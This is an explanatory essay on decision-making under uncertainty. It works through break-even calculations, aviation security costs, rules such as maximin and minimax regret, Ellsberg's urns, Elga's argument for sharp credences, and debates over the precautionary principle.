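Parents face a version of the walker's problem when they decide how closely to watch their children. Lenore Skenazy argues in *Free-Range Kids* that many watch them too closely. An Amazon reviewer called Olga complained that Skenazy treated a one in 610,000 chance of a stranger abducting and killing a child as if it were zero. Olga wrote that 115 American children die this way every year, and that parents must try to prevent any preventable danger "regardless of the odds". The economist Bryan Caplan replied to her in January 2010 on Econlib, an economics website.

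Both numbers are claims from the exchange, and one of Caplan's readers remembered the rate as closer to one in a million. The two numbers are consistent with each other if the risk is yearly, since 115 deaths among about 70 million children is roughly one in 610,000. Over an 18-year childhood, that would be about one in 34,000. Olga compared the yearly risk with a one in 100 chance of dying in a car accident, but that figure was for a whole lifetime.

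Caplan agreed that rare dangers exist and that precautions against them may be wise. But every parent accepts some preventable risks. Parents could make their children wear helmets in the car, or keep them at home behind bricked-up windows. Caplan thought these precautions absurd because they add very little safety and impose a large burden, and he said the same of watching a nine-year-old constantly.

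Whether he is right depends on how bad the loss is, as the break-even formula shows. Suppose constant supervision takes an extra hour a day and the parent values that time at $10 an hour, or $3,650 a year. At a risk of one in 610,000, even perfect protection is worthwhile only if losing the child would be worse than losing about $2.2 billion. One reader thought figures of this size could be reasonable. If a child's life is worth $1 billion to a parent, it makes sense to spend $500 to remove a one-in-a-million danger.

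But a parent who says this has to apply the same value elsewhere. Another reader put an American's chance of dying in a car accident at one in 10,000 a year. If a helmet removed a tenth of that danger, it would be worth $10,000 a year to someone who values a child's life at $1 billion, but few parents buy their children helmets for the car. Caplan similarly claimed that car travel is forty times more lethal per minute than unsupervised loitering at a mall.

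Several readers raised the better objection that abductions may be rare because parents guard their children so closely. Since p in the formula is the chance of harm without the precaution, the observed rate would then be too low. One reader imagined that only one child in 10,000 wanders freely and that all the victims come from this group, which would make aَfree-roaming child's chance of abduction one in 61. Another doubted that the effect could be large, because many poor children already play unsupervised and abductions are still very rare. If one child in ten is unsupervised and those children suffer all the abductions, their chance is one in 61,000, and the loss at which constant supervision pays falls to about $220 million.

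The exchange doesn't give the share of children who are unsupervised, so we can't tell from it how much supervision is worthwhile. But it is enough to reject Olga's rule. A duty to prevent every preventable danger, regardless of the odds, would require the helmets and the bricked-up windows too. The rule also ignores the harm of constant supervision since, as one reader pointed out, children who are never left alone lose independence and self-reliance.

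### Air marshals and cockpit doors

Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, applied the break-even method to measures against another attack like September 11, 2001. They estimated the total loss from that day at up to $200 billion, including deaths, physical damage and harm to the economy. For a single hijacked airliner flown into a building, they used a loss of $50 billion, with low and high estimates of $10 billion and $100 billion.

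The hardest quantity to estimate was r, because several layers of security already protect against hijacking. Stewart and Mueller assumed that each of 11 checks before boarding stops only 10% of the plots that reach it, so together they stop 69% (1 − 0.9^11 ≈ 0.69). The crew, the passengers, any police officers on board and locked, hardened cockpit doors raise the total to 93%. Air marshals, the armed officers who travel among the passengers, can stop only the remaining 7%. Stewart and Mueller assumed that marshals would be on one in ten of the flights that hijackers chose and would always succeed. Marshals would then stop about 0.6% of all attempts, which Stewart and Mueller rounded up to 1%.

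The break-even rate for air marshals is therefore $1.2 billion ÷ (0.01 × $50 billion), or 2.4 attempts a year. The table compares this with three cheaper measures. Secondary barriers are light gates that block the aisle whenever the cockpit door opens in flight. The row for hardened doors uses Stewart and Mueller's assumptions and a cost of $40 million a year, their best estimate in an earlier report.

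| Measure | Cost per year | Extra share of attempts stopped | Break-even rate of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened cockpit doors | $40 million | 20% | 1 in 250 years |
| Secondary barriers | $13.5 million | 5% | 1 in 200 years |
| Armed pilots | $22 million | 2% | 1 in 45 years |
| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | 1% | 2.4 per year |

Stewart and Mueller call these "otherwise successful" attacks, but their 1% is a share of all attempts, including the 93% that other layers would stop. If we count only hijackings that would get past every other layer, air marshals stop 10% of them and pay for themselves if there are at least 0.24 a year, or about one every four years. That threshold is less implausible than 2.4 a year, but such attacks still happen far less often than that.

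The percentages are judgments rather than measurements, so Stewart and Mueller tried more favourable ones. Even if air marshals stop 2% of attempts and the loss is $100 billion, they are worth their cost only if there is more than one attempt every two years. Barriers are worth their cost at less than one attempt every 20 years, even on the least favourable figures. Stewart and Mueller also found that installing the barriers, doubling the budget for armed pilots and cutting the air marshals' budget by three-quarters would stop an extra 5.8% of attempts. Keeping all the air marshals would raise that to 5.9%, at a cost of $900 million a year.

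Defenders of the air marshals say the marshals deter attackers. The US Government Accountability Office found that the marshals had no evidence of having averted a single attack, according to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Deterrence seldom leaves evidence, so the marshals may still deter some attacks, but the effect would have to be strong to close so large a gap. An opinion piece in Police Magazine rejects risk assessment here and argues that officials should consider what an attack like September 11 cost the country. The break-even calculation already includes that cost. If there were one attempt per century, air marshals would be worth their cost only if a successful attack did $12 trillion of damage, sixty times the highest estimate for September 11.

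### Where the method fails

**The loss is hard to price.** The walker's $200,000 was an assumption, and many people would refuse to name any such sum for a child. The price can be left until last, but only by assuming a probability of attack. Stewart and Mueller, in *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*, assumed one September 11 every ten years. They calculated that hardened doors cost $800,000 for each life they save and air marshals $180 million, while American regulators usually accept $1 million to $10 million. Similarly, a walker who accepts the national estimate of one attack in 80,000 walks can work out that the taxi pays if an attack would be worse than losing $1.6 million. Even a correct price may not be enough, since an individual can't absorb a ruinous loss as a government can, and may sensibly pay more than the expected loss to avoid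 one. If the loss has no upper limit, the break-even probability can be arbitrarily close to zero.

**The precaution has its own dangers.** A hardened cockpit door protects hijackers who have already got through it. Passengers may hesitate to fight back if they think there is an air marshal on board, and in 2005 air marshals killed an unarmed, innocent passenger at a Florida airport. If q is the chance that a precaution causes a harm as bad as the one it guards against, its expected cost is C + qL, and the threshold becomes

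p* = (C + qL) ÷ (r × L)

If one taxi ride in 50,000 ends in a crash or an assault as bad as the attack the walker fears, that risk adds the equivalent of $4 to the fare and raises the threshold from one in 10,000 to about one in 8,300. But the walker may know no more about q, the probability of such harm in a taxi, than about p, the probability of an attack on foot. If q could be as high as p, the taxi might not be worth taking even if it were free.

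The method works well for air marshals because hardly anyone thinks that hijackers make several attempts a year. It doesn't settle whether the walker should take a $20 taxi, because the break-even probability of one in 10,000 falls within the range that the evidence allows. Some probabilities in that range favour the taxi and others favour walking. The method would settle the choice at some other fares. The walker should take any fully protective ride that costs less than 80 cents, the expected loss at the lower end of the range, and refuse any that costs more than $40, the expected loss at the upper end.

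## Rules for choosing with a range of probabilities or none

The break-even method leaves the walker undecided about the $20 taxi, and the choice is harder with less evidence. Suppose the walker is in an unfamiliar city, has no crime records, and can say only that the chance of attack is between one in a million and one in 1,000. The expected loss from walking is then anywhere between 20 cents and $200. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, including some that ignore probabilities and others that use the whole range.

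### Rules that use only the outcomes

The stranger either would or would not attack someone who walked home tonight. The table shows the loss from each choice in either case, and the regret, which is how much worse off the walker ends up than with the better choice.

| Choice | Loss if he would attack | Loss if he would not | Regret if he would attack | Regret if he would not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
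| Taxi | $20 | $20 | $0 | $20 |
| Walk | $200,000 | $0 | $199,980 | $0 |

Under maximin, the walker compares only the worst outcomes, which are losing $20 by taking the taxi or $200,000 by walking, and so takes the taxi. The rule comes from game theory, where it makes sense when one player's gain is the other's loss, because the opponent is looking for the move that hurts most. Around 1950 the statistician Abraham Wald extended it to decisions without an opponent. Most strangers on the street are not opponents, but a walker who follows maximin would pay almost $200,000 to avoid one. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends maximin in public policy, but only under restrictive conditions.

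In 1951 Savage proposed a variant, minimax regret, which picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The taxi's largest regret is $20 and walking's is $199,980, so the walker again takes the taxi. As the fare rises, the taxi's largest regret rises and walking's falls, until they are equal at a fare of $100,000.

In the same year the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule that also takes account of the best outcome. The walker puts a weight w, between 0 and 1, on the worst outcome of each option and the rest of the weight on the best:

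weighted loss of walking = w × $200,000 + (1 − w) × $0

The taxi costs $20 in every case, so the walker should take it if w is more than one in 10,000. This equals the break-even probability because, with two outcomes, the weight enters the sum as a probability would. But Hurwicz intended the weight to express a person's pessimism rather than the evidence about a particular street, so someone with a weight of 1% would pay up to $2,000 for the taxi on any street.

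None of the three rules uses what the walker knows about the chance of attack. If the police reported that this chance was at most one in a billion, maximin and minimax regret would still favour the taxi.

### Rules that use the range

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out another rule in 1989. The walker works out the expected loss of each option at every probability in the range, then chooses the option whose worst expected loss is smallest. The worst expected loss is $200 for walking and $20 for the taxi, so the walker takes the taxi. Unlike maximin, this rule responds to evidence. If good records lowered the upper end of the range to one in 20,000, the worst expected loss from walking would be $10, and the walker should walk.

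Regret can be worked out over a range too. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, do this for a doctor who must choose between watching a patient and treating aggressively, without knowing how likely it is that the patient is ill. The walker's choice has the same structure. Write C for the fare, L for the loss from an attack, and p_low and p_high for the ends of the range. Then

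largest regret from walking = p_high × L − C = $200 − $20 = $180

largest regret from the taxi = C − p_low × L = $20 − $0.20 = $19.80

The taxi has the smaller regret whenever

(p_low + p_high) ÷ 2 > C ÷ L

The walker should take the taxi if the midpoint of the range is above the break-even probability. Here the midpoint is about one in 2,000, well above the break-even probability of one in 10,000. In the walker's home district, the midpoint was one in 9,800, which is only slightly above break-even, but the walker should still take the taxi.

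The results of both rules depend almost entirely on the upper end of the range. Lowering it from one in 1,000 to one in 11,000 would reverse both results, but changing the lower end from one in a million to zero would make almost no difference. The upper end is also the part careful people are likely to dispute.

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a more permissive test, E-admissibility, under which an option is acceptable if it has the best expected value on at least one probability in the range. Taking the taxi is better at one in 1,000 and walking is better at one in a million, so the walker may do either. Levi's full rule adds conditions that depend on the person's values and may narrow the choice. Even without these conditions, E-admissibility rules out paying $300 for a taxi or refusing one that costs 10 cents, since no probability in the range would justify either.

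### When the taxi driver is a stranger too

Now suppose the taxi is no longer perfectly safe, because the driver is also a stranger who might attack and do the same $200,000 of harm. The worst outcome of taking the taxi is now a loss of $200,020, including the $20 fare, while the worst outcome of walking is still a loss of $200,000. Maximin therefore now favors walking, because its worst outcome is $20 better.

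Minimax regret also switches to walking. The taxi's largest regret is $200,020, if the driver attacks and the man on the street would not have done so. Walking's largest regret, in the opposite case, is still $199,980. Hurwicz's rule now favors walking whatever the weight, because the taxi's best and worst outcomes each cost $20 more than walking's.

The walker has learned nothing about how often drivers attack their passengers, and the three verdicts would be the same even if it happened once in a billion rides. The rules that use a range need an estimate for the driver as well. Suppose the walker estimates that between one ride in ten million and one in 50,000 ends in an attack. This adds between 2 cents and $4 to the expected cost of the taxi. The taxi's worst expected loss is then $24, still far below the $200 for walking, and its largest regret is $23.80, against $179.98 for walking.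 The worst expected loss would favour walking only if the upper end of the driver's range exceeded about one in 1,100, which would make drivers nearly as dangerous as the street might be.

| Rule | Highest fare at which a safe taxi is worth taking | Verdict on the $20 taxi if the driver might attack |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | $200,000 | Walk |
| Minimax regret over outcomes | $100,000 | Walk |
| Hurwicz's rule, with a weight of 1% | $2,000 | Walk |
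| Worst expected loss over the range | $200 | Taxi |
| Minimax regret over the range | $100.10 | Taxi |
| E-admissibility | $200, but optional above 20 cents | Either |

This is a strong objection to the rules based only on outcomes. Almost every precaution could conceivably end in disaster, and once someone points this out, those rules give a far-fetched disaster the same weight as a likely one. The choice then depends on trivial differences such as the fare.

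### Ellsberg's urns

People seem to care whether they know the odds. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Daniel Ellsberg (1961) described two urns, each containing 100 balls, all red or black. In one urn, exactly 50 are red. Nobody has any information about the proportion in the other. A person names a colour, draws a ball and wins $100 if it is that colour.

Most people Ellsberg asked did not mind which colour they bet on within either urn. But they preferred the urn with known contents whether they had to bet on red or on black. A small minority preferred the urn with unknown contents both times.

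Neither pattern fits a single set of credences. Someone who prefers to bet on red from the known urn seems to think red has a chance below 50% in the unknown one. Preferring the known urn for black implies that black's chance in the unknown urn is also below 50%. But every ball there is red or black, so the two chances must add up to 100%. Savage's theory requires that probabilities can be inferred from choices, and Ellsberg concluded that nobody could infer them from choices like these.

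He relied on informal answers from colleagues and seminar audiences, but later laboratory experiments found the same preference. Some of the people he asked changed their answers when they saw the conflict. Others, including Savage himself, thought it over and kept their choices.

Maximin can't explain the preference for the known urn, because the worst outcome of every bet is nothing. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule can explain it. If the chance of red in the unknown urn could be anything from 0 to 1, the worst expected winnings from a $100 bet on red are $0, compared with $50 from the known urn. Ellsberg's explanation was less extreme. He thought that people act as if the worst were somewhat more likely than their best estimate suggests. His formula is a weighted average of the expected value on the best estimate and the worst expected value, and the more a person trusts the estimate, the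 more weight it gets. If the walker's best estimate is the national figure of one in 80,000, the expected loss is $2.50, and the worst expected loss is $200. The average is more than $20, and so favours the taxi, unless the walker puts more than about 91% of the weight on the best estimate.

The experiment doesn't establish that these preferences are reasonable, though Ellsberg thought they were. The statistician Howard Raiffa pointed out that people who dislike the unknown urn can toss a coin to decide which colour to bet on. This gives them an even chance of winning, whatever mix of colours the urn contains, so they have no reason to pay extra for the known urn. Fox and Tversky (1995), in *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance*, found that the preference seems to disappear when people judge an uncertain bet without a clearer one to compare it with. If so, the walker might pay more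 to avoid the street merely because somebody has just quoted the accident rate for taxis, which is a poor reason because hearing that rate doesn't make the street more dangerous.

### The case for a single credence

Bayesians, who follow Savage in treating probability as personal, think the walker needs no special rule. They hold that a rational person has a single credence in an attack, however rough its basis, and chooses the option with the best expected value. Uncertainty about the true chance requires no further rule, because the expected loss depends only on the average of the chances the person considers possible. Defenders of ranges object that this average has the same problem as the principle of indifference. Spreading belief evenly over the chances gives an average of about one in 2,000, which favours the taxi, while spreading it evenly over the number of walks per attack gives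 about one in 145,000, which favours walking.

Adam Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) gives the best-known argument that people should have single credences even when the evidence seems to call for a range. In his example, a stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste. It is natural to say that the evidence supports no exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste, only a range such as 10% to 80%. Elga argues that there is no good account of how a person with such a range should act.

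Suppose someone whose credence in a claim ranges from 10% to 80% is offered two bets on it, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, so someone who knows that both bets are coming and cares only about money should not refuse both. A person with a single credence never would, because Bet A is worth taking below 60% and Bet B above 40%, so at least one is always worth taking. But with a range from 10% to 80%, E-admissibility permits refusing each bet, so the person may refuse both and give up a guaranteed $5.

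The walker can lose money in the same way. E-admissibility permits the walker to pay $150 for a taxi on Monday and refuse one for $1 on Tuesday, even if the two nights are equally dangerous. Walking on Monday and riding on Tuesday would have carried the same danger and cost $149 less.

Elga considers several ways to repair the rule, including betting according to the midpoint of the range, which is 45% here. A ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true would then be worth exactly $45. Elga finds it odd that evidence too vague to fix an exact credence should fix an exact price. The same objection applies to minimax regret over a range, which turns the walker's vague evidence into a maximum fare of $100.10.

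Another repair lets each choice narrow the range, so that someone who refuses Bet A comes to think the claim at least 60% likely and then accepts Bet B. Elga objects that under this rule a person unsure about the weather would become confident of rain by putting on a poncho, or of sunshine by putting on a suede jacket, although clothes are no evidence about the weather. A third repair requires later choices to fit earlier ones. Elga replies that a person who cares only about money faces the same gains and losses from Bet B whether or not she has refused Bet A, so her refusal should make no difference.

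Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defended the rule of comparing worst expected values, and Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, conceded that his argument does not defeat this rule. Someone who follows the rule can foresee that if she accepts Bet A, she will also accept Bet B, because the two bets together guarantee her $5, while Bet A alone could lose her $10. She can also foresee that if she refuses Bet A, she will refuse Bet B and gain nothing, so she accepts both.

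But Elga pointed out that the same rule, though it is meant to respect evidence, can make people pay to avoid relevant information. Suppose someone draws a ball from each of Ellsberg's urns, and a person holds a ticket that pays $100 if the ball from the known urn is red. Under this rule the ticket is worth $50. A friend who has seen both balls offers to say only whether their colours match. If they match, the chance that the known urn's ball is red equals the chance of red in the unknown urn, which could be anything. If they don't match, it equals the chance of black in that urn, which is just as uncertain. Either answer cuts the ticket's worst expected value to zero, so its owner would then sell it for a dollar. An owner who foresees this would pay the friend to keep quiet.

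Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with ranges of probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that Elga's objection fails if an imprecise credence is a case of vagueness, like the lack of an exact height at which a person becomes tall. Levi accepted that his rule sometimes permits refusing both bets, and thought that requiring people to use the same probability for every choice was too rigid.

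Elga's argument is strong against judging each choice separately by E-admissibility. It is much weaker against ranges in general, since it does not refute at least one rule for using them. A single credence would not give the walker much guidance either, since Elga says his view may allow people with the same evidence to hold different credences, and two consistent walkers can still disagree about the taxi.

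### Outcomes that nobody has listed

All these rules assume that the walker has a complete list of possibilities, which decision theorists call the state space, but something may happen that is not on the list. Dominitz and Manski give the example of two economists who modelled how the US Federal Reserve learned about inflation from 1960 onwards. The model supposed that the Federal Reserve had divided its belief among three theories. Economists had not yet invented two of them in 1959, so the model gave each of these a starting probability of 0.01. Dominitz and Manski think it would have been more accurate to put those two theories in a "residual state", a catch-all for whatever nobody has thought of.

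Dominitz and Manski also propose giving each state a degree of membership in the list of possible states, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (fully on the list), whereas standard theory puts a state either on the list or off it. These degrees are not probabilities and need not add up to one. The decision-maker multiplies the regret in each state by its degree of membership, then looks for the largest result.

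This makes the choice depend less on the upper end of a range. Suppose, for simplicity, that the chance of attack in the unfamiliar city is either one in a million or one in 1,000, and that the walker finds the higher figure hard to believe and gives it a membership of 0.1. The weighted regret from walking falls from $180 to $18. The weighted regret from taking the taxi is still $19.80, so the walker should now walk.

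The residual state needs different treatment because nobody can say how good or bad each option's outcome would be in it. Dominitz and Manski suggest setting limits on how much better or worse one option could be than another. They use these limits to interpret a 2013 argument by Simon Grant and John Quiggin, who considered a choice between an option whose consequences are well understood and one that is "subject to unfavorable surprises". If most surprises are unpleasant, a calculation based only on known risks will make the second option look better than it is, which gives people a reason to choose the first.

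Suppose the chance of attack on a street with good records is between one in 250,000 and one in 20,000. The expected loss from walking is then at most $10, so walking is better than a $20 taxi throughout the range. The largest regret from taking the taxi is $19.20. Suppose also that some unlisted danger could make walking up to $1,000 worse than the taxi, and that no unlisted event could make it better. If the residual state has a membership of 0.05, the weighted regret from walking is $50, which exceeds $19.20, so the walker should take the taxi. If the membership is below about 0.02, walking is still the better choice.

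The result depends on surprises threatening only one of the options. If an unlisted event could equally make the taxi $1,000 worse than walking, the taxi's weighted regret is always at least as large as walking's, and the possibility of such an event is no reason to pay the fare. Grant and Quiggin's argument is therefore sound only where one option is better understood than the other. That is plausible when comparing a familiar medicine with a new one, but much less so when comparing a walk down the street with a ride in a stranger's car. Dominitz and Manski admit that people may find it hard to give the residual state any degree of membership, and they plan to study whether people can use such numbers.

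### Choosing what is good enough

Engineers and planners often look for an option that would be acceptable whatever the true probability is. Gutfraind (2023), in *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty*, interviewed experts in counter-terrorism and electrical engineering and found that they used very similar strategies. Both groups built several layers of defence and designed systems to withstand shocks and recover from them. Gutfraind also collected more than 110 strategies, each used in at least two fields. Most aim for a "satisficing" solution, the economist Herbert Simon's term for one that is good enough rather than the best possible. The collection shows that people can apply these strategies without precise forecasts, but it is not a test of whether they produce better results than a rough calculation would.

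Robust satisficing turns this approach into a rule. The walker sets a limit on acceptable expected loss and chooses the option that stays within it over the widest range of probabilities. With a limit of $50, the safe taxi is acceptable throughout the range from one in a million to one in 1,000. Walking is acceptable only if the chance of attack is below one in 4,000, so the taxi is the more robust choice. With a limit of $15, the taxi is never acceptable and walking is acceptable below about one in 13,000, so walking is the more robust choice. The limit is a judgment about what the walker can bear, and it can decide the result, as Hurwicz's weight can.

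The rule is more useful when the walker can think of other options. Suppose a detour along a busy, well-lit road costs $2 worth of time and removes four-fifths of the danger. Its expected cost is between $2.04 and $42, so it meets the $50 limit throughout the range, as the taxi does. It is also cheaper than the taxi unless the chance of attack is above about one in 2,200. Under the $15 limit, the detour is acceptable if the chance of attack is no higher than about one in 3,100, which is much higher than the limit allows for walking straight home. A walker who is unsure which limit to set can therefore take the detour under either.

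## The precautionary principle and its critics

Governments face the walker's problem when they decide whether to allow a new chemical, crop or technology that might do serious harm. Many have adopted the precautionary principle, the general idea that people should guard against a danger without waiting for proof of it. West Germany made the idea part of its environmental policy in the 1970s, in response to acid rain and the pollution of the North Sea, and the European Union later added it to its treaties. Part of its appeal comes from past mistakes. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains, governments often ignored early warnings and so allowed damage that they could have prevented by acting sooner.

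### Weak and strong versions

*The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) reports that more than 20 definitions of the precautionary principle exist, and they differ widely in what they require. The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under this version, governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental damage when there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage".

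In January 1998, 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists agreed on a stronger version at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement, in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautions whenever an activity might harm human health or the environment, "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". The statement also places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, rather than on the public. Kaivanto quotes a still stricter version from 2002. Read literally, it sets a higher standard of proof than criminal courts use, because an activity may not go ahead until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur.

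| Version | Harm that triggers it | Does cost matter? | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (Rio) | Serious or irreversible | Yes, measures must be cost-effective | Not specified |
| Strong (Wingspread) | Any harm to health or the environment | Not mentioned | On the proponent |
| Strictest | Significant harm to health or the environment | Not mentioned | On the proponent, who must show that no harm will occur |

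Suppose a town council is responsible for an unlit footpath on which people make 30,000 night walks a year. The chance of attack per walk is somewhere between one in 250,000 and one in 5,000, as in the walker's home district. If each attack does $200,000 of harm, attacks on the path do between $24,000 and $1.2 million of harm a year. Lamps would cost $10,000 a year and halve the danger, so they would prevent at least $12,000 of harm a year. Because this is more than the lamps cost even at the lowest probability in the range, under the weak version the council should not put off buying them until it has better records.

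*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent* reports that some critics call weak versions trivial because nobody thinks that precautions require certainty. But officials do sometimes ignore a danger because they cannot quantify it. In *Uncertainty*, Farber (2012) gives the example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which refused on these grounds to discuss terrorist attacks on nuclear facilities in its environmental impact statements. The weak version rules out that reasoning. Its real limitation is that it applies only to "cost-effective" precautions. If the lamps cost $100,000 a year, they would be worth buying at some probabilities in the range and not at others, so the principle would not help the council decide.

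### Sunstein's objection

Under the strong version, anyone who wants to keep the footpath open has to prove that it is safe. Nobody can do that, so the council should close it. But people who can't use the path will walk along the main road, which has no pavement, and a car may hit them. Closing the path therefore also raises a threat to human health, and the people who want it closed can't prove that closing it is harmless either.

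The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all", because regulation, inaction and every step in between carry dangers of their own. For example, if a government keeps a new drug off the market until its maker has proved it safe, some patients may die for lack of it.

Sunstein argued that so many people find the principle helpful because they notice only some of the dangers. People dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so they worry more about the harm a new drug might do than about the cures they would miss without it. They tend to think of nature as benign and technology as dangerous. They worry about dangers that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, and pay little attention to others, such as heat waves. They concentrate on how bad an outcome would be and forget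 how unlikely it is. They also overlook the wider effects of regulation, including the new dangers it can create.

According to Farber, supporters reply that people handle probabilities badly anyway, and that the principle helps to correct this. That may be true of some dangers, but it does not help a council that has to choose between two of them. The Wingspread participants wanted decision-makers to examine all the alternatives, "including no action", but gave no way to rank alternatives that might all do harm. Sunstein seems to make the same objection to their version, that it cannot guide a choice unless something else first determines which dangers count.

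### Gardiner's conditions

One way to meet the objection is to apply the principle to fewer cases, as Stephen Gardiner's *A core precautionary principle* (2006) does with maximin. He illustrates the rule with a choice between two gambles. The first pays $100 or gets you shot, and the second pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, it seems foolish to risk being shot for an extra $50.

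Gardiner took three conditions for using maximin from the philosopher John Rawls, and added the last one below:

- Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
- The people choosing care little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have outcomes that those people cannot accept.
- The dangers under consideration are realistic.

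The walker in the unfamiliar city meets all four conditions. There are no crime records, $20 matters little, an attack would be terrible, and strangers do sometimes attack people, so the walker should take the taxi. The town council does not meet the conditions, because the people it sends onto the main road could also die, so the cautious option guarantees very little.

The requirement of realism is meant to keep far-fetched disasters from determining the choice, as one did when, under plain maximin, the walker had to avoid a taxi because the driver might attack. But taxi drivers have attacked passengers too, though less often than strangers have attacked people on the street. To treat one danger as realistic and dismiss the other, the walker needs at least a rough idea of how likely each is.

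Gardiner thought that climate change met the conditions. The climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage could be catastrophic, and the cost of stabilising emissions, though large, seemed manageable. The last step is the most doubtful, because a cost can be manageable for the world economy and still matter a great deal to people who cannot afford higher energy prices. Dropping the requirement that people care little about the gains would extend the rule to many more cases but remove much of its justification.

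Other philosophers have questioned whether maximin is the right foundation for the precautionary principle. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a handful of practices from navigation fit our intuitions about caution better than Gardiner's single rule. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) bases the principle on risk aversion, which means giving worse outcomes extra weight even when their probabilities are known, so the justification for precaution does not depend on ignorance of the probabilities.

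### Maximin for regulators

Sunstein later partly agreed with Gardiner. In a paper on regulation under Knightian uncertainty, he accepted that regulators sometimes face such uncertainty and that maximin can be reasonable when they do.

He first set aside the cases that don't need it. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, regulators should adopt it without knowing where in that range they fall. The decision is difficult when a technology's costs and benefits could each be anything from zero to $900 billion.

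Economists have long objected that only someone with an unlimited fear of risk would follow maximin. Sunstein thought this was a mistake, because the objection depends on the worst outcome being very improbable, and here nobody knows whether it is. He also rejected Milton Friedman's view that we can treat people as if they gave every event a probability. He pointed out that one could infer probabilities from his two Labradors' choices about cars and strangers, but that doesn't mean the dogs know the odds. He gave more weight to the objections that maximin is trivial when precautions cost almost nothing, and that regulators can usually put at least some limits on a probability.

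Sunstein proposed asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people would lose by guarding against it. Suppose one option leads to either 10 or −5 and another to either 15 or −6. Under maximin, the first is the better choice because its worst outcome is less bad. Sunstein would choose it only if the difference between −5 and −6 matters greatly, as it would if lives depended on it.

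These questions resemble the break-even method. If the bad outcome is equally likely under both options, the first option is better on average only when that likelihood exceeds five in six, since it gives up 5 in the good case to gain 1 in the bad case. If the difference between the bad outcomes is worth 1,000 rather than 1, the threshold falls to about one in 200. Regulators can therefore use Sunstein's method without a probability when the threshold is extremely high or low, but otherwise they still need some idea of how likely the bad outcome is.

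He gave another reason for not using maximin everywhere. A society that spent heavily to eliminate each of 1,000 possible catastrophes could run out of money after the first few and have nothing left for lesser disasters that were 90% likely.

Sunstein applied this reasoning to artificial intelligence. He doubted that anyone had a basis for saying whether the chance of AI doing horrific harm within 50 years was 10% or 60%. Eliminating the worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, so Gardiner's condition that people care little about the gains does not hold. Yet he concluded that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and it would be imprudent to wait and learn, and he gave AI as an example. If people end up taking too many precautions, he wrote, "so be it". He did not say how strong the measures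 should be, and he admitted that no simple rule can replace judgment in the hardest cases.

Farber offers a rule that takes the gains into account from the start. Officials choose the best and worst outcomes that are plausible enough to consider, then decide how much weight to give each, as in Hurwicz's rule. If one model of a project predicts $1 billion of harm and another predicts $10 billion, an official who puts 70% of the weight on the worse model would count the harm as $7.3 billion. Farber thinks this approach supports strong precautions against climate change and weaker ones against nanotechnology. The chosen weight shows how pessimistic the official is, so other people can dispute it, but the rule gives no reason to prefer 70% to 30%.

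### The argument from ruin

Another defence of the principle is that small risks accumulate when people take them repeatedly. If each exposure carries an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin, the chance of surviving 1,000 of them is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. After 5,000 exposures it is below 1%. People who keep accepting risks of this size will almost certainly be ruined eventually, even if each risk looks acceptable by itself.

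Taleb, Read and colleagues use this argument in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) to defend a strong principle for a small class of dangers, those that risk ruin. They define ruin as harm that is irreversible and spreads through a whole system, such as the extinction of humanity. They would require anyone proposing an activity that carries such a risk to show with near-certainty that it is safe. They recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis for everything else.

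This restriction lets Taleb and colleagues answer the complaint that the principle would stop people from crossing the road. A pedestrian's fatal mistake doesn't kill everyone else. Neither would an attack on the person walking home at night, however bad it would be for that person. They also exempt vaccines and small amounts of nuclear power, because they think any damage would stay local. They do not exempt genetically modified crops, which can spread and interbreed with wild plants, and which people eat all over the world.

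Their arithmetic is correct, but it does not fully justify their conclusion that we should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if ruin were inevitable. Ruin is inevitable only if people keep taking the risk and the risk does not shrink fast enough. A single exposure at 1 in 1,000 leaves a 99.9% chance of survival. If people learn enough from each exposure to halve the risk of the next, the total chance of ruin stays below 1 in 500 however long they continue.

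A more serious difficulty is that refusing a technology can also be ruinous. Suppose, with invented figures, that disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year. A new technology would halve that risk, but its first use has a 1 in 100 chance of killing everyone.

chance of surviving 1,000 years without it = 0.999^1,000 = about 37%

chance of surviving 1,000 years with it = 0.99 × 0.9995^1,000 = about 60%

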